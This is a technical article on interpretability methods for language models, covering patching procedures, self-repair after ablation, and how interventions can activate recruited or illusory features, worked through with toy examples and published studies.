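Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes that carry it, provides standard names for these quantities. A course page from Northeastern University defines the total effect of one variable on another as its direct effect plus its indirect effect, where the indirect effect passes through other variables. For the ablation of $A$:

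$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-2}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(-2 + 3)}_{\text{indirect, through } B \text{ and } C}$$

The sum is exact because the logit adds its inputs. If the effect of $B$ on the output depended on the value of $A$, the measured indirect effect would depend on which value of $A$ the analyst held fixed.

Iterative patching across all the later layers uses the replacement model to estimate the total effect, while direct-effects patching gives the direct effect. Constrained patching gives a result between the two, unless the range makes it equal to one of them. It includes every route that bypasses the MLPs inside the range, regardless of what the route passes through afterwards.

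The indirect effect of +1 is itself a poor summary, since it combines a loss of 2 through $B$ with a gain of 3 through $C$. Path patching can separate the two. Ordinary patching inserts a value from another prompt and tests how far it moves the output towards that prompt's answer (Nanda, *Attribution Patching*). Path patching restricts this test to one route (osteele, *Causal Interventions*). The researcher changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other recipient with its original input. Components after the end of the route then respond as usual.

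To test the route from $A$ through $B$, a researcher would give $B$ the input it would receive if $A$ were 0, while $C$ and the logit still received $A = 4$. $B$ falls to 0 and the logit to 2, a change of −2. The same test on the route through $C$ raises $C$ to 3 and the logit to 7, a change of +3. These two changes and the direct effect of −2 add up to −1, which matches the total. Constrained patching can be understood as path patching applied to many routes at once, where the range determines which routes are included.

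Path patching requires the researcher to specify the route beforehand. The baseline graph has no node for $C$, so a researcher working from it would have no reason to test a route through $C$.

Terminology varies across the literature. Hanna and colleagues call the effect of setting a feature to zero, through all possible pathways, the feature's total effect. Marks and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), estimate indirect effects. They treat the change from one prompt to another as the cause and the feature as the intermediate variable, so the indirect effect is the part of that change's influence that passes through the feature. Both definitions involve changing a feature and letting everything after it respond. The results may still differ, because Hanna and colleagues set the feature to zero, while Marks and colleagues set it to its value on another prompt.

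Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate these effects, because a separate run for every feature would take a lot of compute. The simplest version multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient of the output at baseline. For $A$, that gradient is 0.5 directly, plus 0.5 through $B$, plus 0 through $C$, whose ReLU is flat while $C$ is inactive. Multiplying by the change of −4 predicts a logit of 0. This matches the prediction from the active paths only because the method never makes the change that would switch $C$ on. Marks and colleagues also use a more accurate method that combines gradients taken at several values between the old activation and the new one. It can detect the effect of $C$ if some of those values of $A$ are below 3.

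### Why a confirmed direct edge is weak evidence

Suppose a graph shows that feature $A$ excites feature $B$, which excites feature $C$, which promotes some token. A researcher inhibits $A$ and finds that $B$ becomes less active. The graph predicts this, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that with frozen attention patterns the prediction was almost certain to succeed.

The intervention adds a multiple of $A$'s decoder vectors to the stream, carries them along the frozen attention routes and reads them with $B$'s encoder. This repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The agreement is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where $B$ reads the stream. If the range ends earlier, the model's own MLPs can interfere before $B$ reads the stream, so the agreement can still fail.

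The experiment also injects $A$'s decoder vectors whether or not the original model produces that contribution in the way the dictionary describes, so $B$ would respond even if the dictionary had misdescribed the mechanism. The team says the change in $B$ comes "for free" and looks for the informative result further along the chain, where $C$ and the token should change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, after "Digital" is inhibited, a fall in the features that promote an initial D is weaker evidence than a fall in the "DAG" features several steps later.

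This affects how to interpret the 0.72 correlation between graph influence and measured feature-to-feature effects. Each ablation in that test used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the layer where the source feature reads the residual stream. The team calls this choice arbitrary. Only direct effects can reach target features within those three layers, so some of the agreement there probably follows from the arithmetic. Separate correlations for targets inside and outside that range would be more informative.

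Freezing attention also makes agreement easier to obtain further along the chain, because the graph was built with attention frozen too. Some newer replacement models include attention in the dictionary. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds sparse attention units to the transcoder features. Graphs are available for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. In principle, an intervention on such a model could activate silent attention units as well as silent MLP features.

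### Comparing published results

Ameisen and colleagues validate their graphs with constrained patching, whereas Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, uses iterative patching by default. Iterative patching, unlike constrained patching, lets the features in the patching range respond, so two researchers can steer the same feature by the same factor on the same prompt and report different effects without either making a mistake.

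A particular paper may not have used the default, however. When Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California in the Dallas prompt and got "Sacramento", they overrode their library's default and constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21. They chose that range because it was late enough for all the features they had changed to take effect. The 0.30 probability of "Sacramento" was measured under that constraint. Running the same intervention iteratively could give a higher or lower probability, depending on whether the features that respond in those layers favour the new answer.

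In another experiment, they gave Gemma-2 2B a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values while the model wrote a continuation. The continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". They describe this intervention as open-ended and give no range. Constrained patching would be hard to apply here because it needs stored values from a baseline run, which has none for words that only the altered model writes. Results on generated text are therefore more likely to include recruited features than results on a single next token.

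Hanna and colleagues list constrained and direct-effects patching among the library's options but don't define them or specify whether attention patterns and normalisation stay frozen in each mode. The package description on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, covers interventions only as setting features to arbitrary values and observing how the output changes. A direct-effects result can match the graph's edges only if both attention and normalisation are frozen, so anyone relying on that match needs to check the code of the version they use.

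The steering factor alone doesn't determine the effect, so to interpret a result, a reader also needs to know the patching procedure, the first and last layers of the range, and how attention and normalisation were treated. Without these details, a weak effect could mean that the feature matters little, that the range cut off the features that normally carry its influence, or that recruited features made up for its loss.

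## Self-repair: later components that respond to an ablation

When a researcher ablates $A$ in the three-unit network, $C$ makes up for most of the loss. Language models respond to ablations in similar ways, which researchers call self-repair. The term means only that later components change and offset part of the ablation's effect, not that they do so for a purpose. Nearly all the evidence concerns attention heads, whole layers and neurons, so it is only indirect evidence about recruited features from a sparse dictionary.

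### Backup name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small picks the next word when a sentence names two people and one gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They called this task indirect object identification and measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other. The model's logit difference averaged 3.56.

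Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the final step, which is to attend to the right name and copy it to the output. In a simulation where each name mover attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The team then mean-ablated all three name movers, averaging over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if the model depended on the name movers as much as the circuit suggested.

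To find what had compensated for the loss, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching that had identified the name movers, but in the ablated model. They picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logit difference and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the repeated name.

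So the backup heads were not inactive in the way a sparse feature can be. A head that raises both logits equally does not change the difference between them, so it looks inactive on this measure even if it writes a lot to the residual stream. An attention head also has no threshold below which it turns off. Its attention weights always sum to one, so it always reads from at least one position.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retested this and found a somewhat larger drop. Ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper's method ranks heads by how much more the output depends on them once the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers while freezing the top-ranked heads at their original outputs reduced the logit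 difference sharply, so changes in those heads account for much of the repair.

The response also seems specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused, and ranked the remaining heads again. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a random backup head above a random other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.94 after removing the name movers and about 0.40 after removing the matched sets.

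### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Models can therefore develop backups without dropout, although dropout may still make them more likely.

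The study compared each layer's direct and total effects on the top token's logit across 1,209 factual prompts. It measured total effects by resample ablation, using values from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers were responsible for the difference. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top token, which the study calls erasure. They lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

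The team measured the overall response by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It tracked the layer's original direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, so a response that restored only a tenth of every loss could score just as high. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs erasing less. The study's tightest correlation is therefore mostly evidence of weaker opposition, although the name "Hydra effect" suggests that other components take over the work of the ablated ones.

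### Turning on, working harder and opposing less

Self-repair covers at least three different responses. In this invented example, a later component gives back 2 units of a logit after an ablation:

| Response | Contribution at baseline | Contribution after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A silent component turns on | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| An active component works harder | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| An opposing component weakens | −2 | 0 | +2 |

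The logit rises by the same amount in all three cases, so measuring it doesn't show which one occurred. Strictly speaking, only the case in which a silent component turns on is recruitment. If the components are sparse features, those in the other two cases are active at baseline, so an attribution graph can include them and predict some of their response.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how an opposing component weakens. It studies L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small). When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. The paper estimates that this behavior, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's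 predictions across a large sample of web text.

In indirect object identification, the predicted token is the right answer, so L10H7 suppresses it. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the logit difference, and called them negative name movers. Ablating the name movers leaves these two heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after that ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

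The backup heads use another mechanism. Normally, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name being copied. When that output is ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. This resembles the release from inhibition that switches on $C$, except that it works through attention and has no threshold. It is still unclear what signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the backup heads' input and removed the direction that directly promotes the correct name, and most of the heads responded about as before.

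Both mechanisms depend on attention patterns changing, so an experiment that freezes those patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they validated their graphs, would block both. A model could therefore show little self-repair in such an experiment and much more when the patterns can change.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Indirect object identification is a narrow task, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. Their main model was Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens from The Pile, its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

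$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{head}$$

where both terms are changes for the correct next token and $DE_{head}$ is the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found partial self-repair of many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. It even occurred for heads in the final layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP could respond. The cause there is the final normalisation. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the denominator falls from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

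$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{head}$$

As an invented example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changes its output.

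This effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the residual stream shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme ratios, and they regard the result as a sign that the effect exists, not a precise measurement.

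Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this loss of the neuron's opposition anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The top contributors varied across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

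Self-repair varies widely around its average. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, in which case ablating a useful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism.

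Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for some self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines the provisional answer in the residual stream, so a later head can do a task if an earlier one hasn't. In support, they report that backup name movers also copy names on general text, and that these heads start doing so on this task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that the heads do ordinary work that another head usually does before them, rather than existing only as backups. The hypothesis explains other components less well. For example, they report anecdotally that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired.

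### Ablation as a dose

Most of these experiments compare a clean run with one ablated run, which isn't enough to tell whether a component switched on abruptly or changed gradually as the intervention got stronger. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention. They argue that the response is gradual, and that the ablation only reveals a fixed coupling between components that already exists in the clean model.

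Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

If the core's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$. They set the activation to

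$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is unchanged. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes its value from the partner.

An ablation that sets the core to a value $v$ therefore gives a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the activation to 4 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation moves it past the false statement's value of 2 and gives a dose of −2. The same ablation would give another pair a different dose, so a standard ablation experiment mixes many doses.

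Next, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the component's coupling to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution at dose 0. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A component with a positive slope is a relay, because its contribution falls with the core's signal.

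Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. These included neurons and directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays.

One Gemma neuron, for example, had a slope of −0.727 and an intercept of −0.332 on true statements. By the fitted line, it contributes about −1.06 in the clean model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. Its response to the core stays the same throughout, even though its contribution changes from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Someone who compared only the clean model with dose −1 could easily conclude that the neuron had taken on a new role.

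A component that switched on would instead produce a curve like $C$'s, flat until the threshold and rising after it. To check the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

This supports a smooth response, but not specifically a linear one. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, and both a quadratic curve and joining neighbouring points predicted them better than a straight line did. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses saturated, so the law can't be extended to the strong negative steering common in work on features. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could look smooth even though every response had a kink.

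The weights provide some further support. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger couplings, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But the alignment does not indicate whether a coupling is positive or negative, and it correlates about as well with the component's contribution in the clean model.

### The backups under the dose law

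Ahmad and colleagues also ran their test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a task other researchers had already chosen and whose heads they had labelled. They dosed two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, on 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

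L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Ahmad and colleagues list five of the seven heads as backups, and the contributions of these five changed gradually instead of appearing only at a certain dose. The remaining head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also dosed L10H7. L11H10 had been receiving much of the name movers' signal through L10H7. Two other backups, outside the seven, barely responded.

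The seventh head to fit the law was L10H0, the name mover that the researchers did not intervene on. It normally supports the right answer, so its negative slope means that it contributes more when the other two name movers weaken. A "counterweight" therefore doesn't always oppose the answer. The sign of a component's baseline contribution is also needed to distinguish one that increases its support for the answer from one that reduces its opposition.

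Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant can be reconciled with this account, although the two seem to conflict. In the clean model, a head contributes $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be zero even if neither term is. Such a head would look dormant in the clean model but still be coupled to the name movers.

The extra damage from joint ablation doesn't distinguish a fixed coupling from a head that switches on either, since both would make joint ablation do more damage than the separate ablations added together. Under the dose law, the damage from ablating a counterweight alone is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$. After the core's signal is gone, the damage from ablating it is $\text{own}_r$, which is larger because $\gamma_r$ is negative.

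This test is small, covering ten heads in one model on one task. Its results also depend heavily on the clean run. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without that run, two of the heads that could respond no longer passed the test, and one that couldn't respond now passed it.

### Which earlier claims survive

The dose law casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that backup heads take on the name-moving role only after an ablation, since five of the heads were already responding to the name movers at baseline. It also casts doubt on the description in *The Hydra Effect* of computations that actively repair themselves, because a fixed coupling can compensate for an ablation without detecting any damage. *The Hydra Effect* itself found that the effects were approximately linear.

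Ahmad and colleagues' challenge to Rushing and Nanda is less secure. They argue that self-repair has a single mechanism and that some of the noise comes from uncontrolled doses. In a balanced set of donor prompts, resample ablation roughly inverts the core's signal half the time and leaves it alone the other half. A component with a fixed slope would then give very different results from one draw to the next. This is a plausible source of noise, but they didn't repeat the experiments on general text, so we don't know how much of the noise it explains.

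They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This doesn't refute the higher figure, which is a share of a head's direct effect when its output is replaced with its output on unrelated text, a change that tends to shrink the stream. The 4.5% is a share of later components' responses to a swap between matched statements, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

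The measured sizes of self-repair hold regardless of the mechanism. Copy suppression and erasure fit the dose law well because both involve components that already reduce support for the answer before any ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no coupling in the clean model and activates only under ablation. Such a component would come close to meeting the definition of a recruited feature.

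### Self-repair among sparse features

*The Hydra Effect* left open whether later layers replace the missing features or only restore the logit. The question still seems open. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested self-repair directly with features from a sparse dictionary.

Results for heads and neurons may not carry over to sparse features, because a feature's threshold can hide a coupling that exists at baseline. In the three-unit network, the pre-activation of $C$ changes linearly with $A$, but $C$ contributes nothing until its pre-activation crosses the threshold. $C$ is therefore a counterweight with a constant slope when measured by its pre-activation, but a recruited feature when measured by its activation. Comparing the contribution of $C$ at $A = 4$ and $A = 3$ would reveal no coupling.

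## When the recruited feature is an artefact

A recruited feature can mislead in two ways. The intervention may put the original model in a state that no input produces, in which case the response is real but is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs. Or the feature may switch on only in the replacement model, while the original model does nothing similar.

### A patch along a mixed direction

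Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a clear case of the first problem. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$act_B' = act_B + (v \cdot act_A - v \cdot act_B)\, v$$

The patch changes the output only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and later components respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues realised that $v$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions. One is causally disconnected, meaning its value differs between the prompts but does not affect later components. The other is dormant, meaning later components would respond to a change in its value, but that value is about the same on both prompts.

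A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, with an activation of (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching either coordinate alone from A into B has no downstream effect, because later components never read the first and the second is the same on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 on both prompts, and later components respond to it.

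Makelov and colleagues also built a small network with this property. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and only the third value carries the signal to it. Patching the diagonal of the first two values from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output, but here the third value is still 1. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the first two units carry the input.

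The main experiment used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first, and the name movers in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 comes between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. The researchers split the learned direction into its connected and disconnected parts and patched each part separately on sentences with new names and templates. For comparison, they repeated the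 procedure in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What they patched | Share of logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part only | 0% | 0% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

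A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, even though that part has no effect on its own. Patching all the neurons should transfer any information the layer carries about name order, but it slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, patching only the part that the name movers read keeps nearly all of the effect.

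In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which destroyed any mechanism the model had learned in those weights. They still found a direction in the neuron activations that changed the output, and its effect was even stronger.

The experiment shows that a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway that carried almost no signal on either prompt. It is not a direct objection to steering sparse features, because a transcoder feature writes to the MLP's output, so an intervention on it bypasses the disconnected space among the neurons. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, since they found no direction there that every later component ignores.

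### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing forces a model's activations to vary only in directions that later components read.

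They tried to show this with the three-unit example. The third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, is the direction (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch the connected part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test appears to reject the correct direction.

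However, this calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes it smaller. The rescaled test doesn't prove Makelov and colleagues right either. The example has a single output and therefore only one connected direction, so the illusory direction passes the test too, and the evidence has to come from real models.

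Wu and colleagues consider a flip rate of about 4% on GPT-2 a failure to find any relevant structure. DAS reached about 85% in their own study of another model. They add that the share of logit difference removed can look impressive when almost nothing changes. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the share is about 50%. This criticism of the measure is fair in general but weaker here, because GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change.

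Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by learning a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained and tested on one pair may only force that pair's answer.

The two groups largely agree on the GPT-2 small measurements, since Wu and colleagues also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree mainly about whether a pathway with no net effect on ordinary inputs belongs to the mechanism. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such a pathway as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel, and that the patch would then merely separate them. They think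 this unlikely, because random weights work as well and near-exact cancellation should be rare, but they admit that there is no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation.

### Divergent representations

Interventions other than DAS can also produce unusual internal states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a representation divergent when it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce. Suppose a model's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. For almost any shape, swapping coordinates between enough pairs of its points produces a state outside it.

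Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). All three moved activations away from the natural distribution. They also mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, where large divergence seems likely.

Divergence can be harmless, depending on the claim. If later layers don't use a direction, moving along it leaves the output unchanged. If they use only the sign of a quantity, changing its size has no effect either, even when the new size never occurs alongside the rest of the activation. A change that later cancels out may not matter to a claim about the output, but it could invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

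The harmful kind, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activates a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural representations in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. Their example has four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three ReLU units whose sum is a score. A positive score means class A. The third unit computes

$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

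Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is inactive on all four states. To turn a class B state into class A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

The patch changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit's pre-activation from −1 to 0.5. The other two units stay inactive, so the score is 0.5 and the decision flips to A. A researcher would see the expected behaviour, but it comes entirely from a unit that no natural state activates. That unit's pre-activation crosses zero only because the patch makes $h_4$ negative, which never happens naturally. The second B state also flips to A, but through the first unit, which is active in one of the natural A states. The same patch can therefore produce the same answer through a naturally active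 unit on one input and through a unit that is never naturally active on another.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. For the first B state, this is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the third unit is inactive and the score is 0. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the second B state moves to the same point and its flip disappears too, although that flip did not involve the third unit. The point is the midpoint of the two natural A states, and no input in the example produces it either. Their other suggestion, auditing which ReLU units are active, distinguishes the two cases better.

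Such an audit would have to cover more than the baseline prompt, because a recruited feature need only be inactive on that prompt, while a hidden pathway is inactive across the natural representations for its context. If a recruited feature often activates on similar prompts, its appearance alone is not evidence of divergence.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value that raises its score. With the third unit at 0.5, the patched network classifies the input as A when the context value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. By the network's formulas, the unpatched network would classify the same input as C only if the context value exceeded 1.25. Finding every such dormant change would require testing every possible context, which is impossible in practice, so Grant and colleagues recommend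 at least varying the context and reporting any divergence.

Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn a direction. It adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for moving the patched activation $\hat h$ away from $h_{CL}$. This target is the average of natural activations that already have the values the patch is meant to produce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

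In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a synthetic task, a modified version of the penalty cut the measured distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions learned with the modified version also worked better on classes not seen in training.

The penalty is a promising start, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it does not target the harmful kind of divergence and that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also helps little with steering a feature by −5, where the researcher chooses the unusual value deliberately.

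### Interference weights

The weights between features can also make an intervention activate an irrelevant feature. A model with far more features than dimensions cannot make all its feature vectors perpendicular, so unrelated features end up with nonzero weights between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They say that avoiding it was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs, which show only features active on the same prompt.

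Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the virtual weight between any two is −0.5. Only the first is active, at 4, and the other two have thresholds of 1. Each of those two receives −2 and stays inactive, as it would have without that input, so the weights have no effect on the output. If a researcher then steers the first feature by multiplying its activation by −1, the other two each receive +2 and become active. The interference weights now affect the output, although the features are unrelated.

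Ameisen and colleagues found many large virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never activated together in about 150 million tokens, but cautioned that the sample could have missed rare combinations. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens would appear only about 15 times in that sample, so the absence of a particular pairing is weak evidence that it never occurs.

A weight between two features can matter even if they never activate together, because one may always suppress the other. In that case, ablating the suppressing feature would activate a real part of the model.

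*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* acknowledges that the earlier work called the unused weights interference without further evidence. It offers better evidence from a one-layer transformer, where each weight's effect on the training loss can be measured. One large weight runs from the token "IN" to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It usually has little effect because other paths strongly suppress "utions".

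Such weights are common in that model. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it helps or harms, since both kinds occur at every magnitude. These measurements describe the model's behaviour on ordinary text. An intervention that silenced the paths opposing "utions" could give the same weight much more influence, although the experiments did not test this.

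### Errors in the replacement model

In the examples so far, the original model does respond to the intervention. But a replacement model can also activate features whose counterparts in the original model do not respond. This can happen even in a local replacement model, because a perturbation can push inactive features over their thresholds while the error terms stay at their baseline values.

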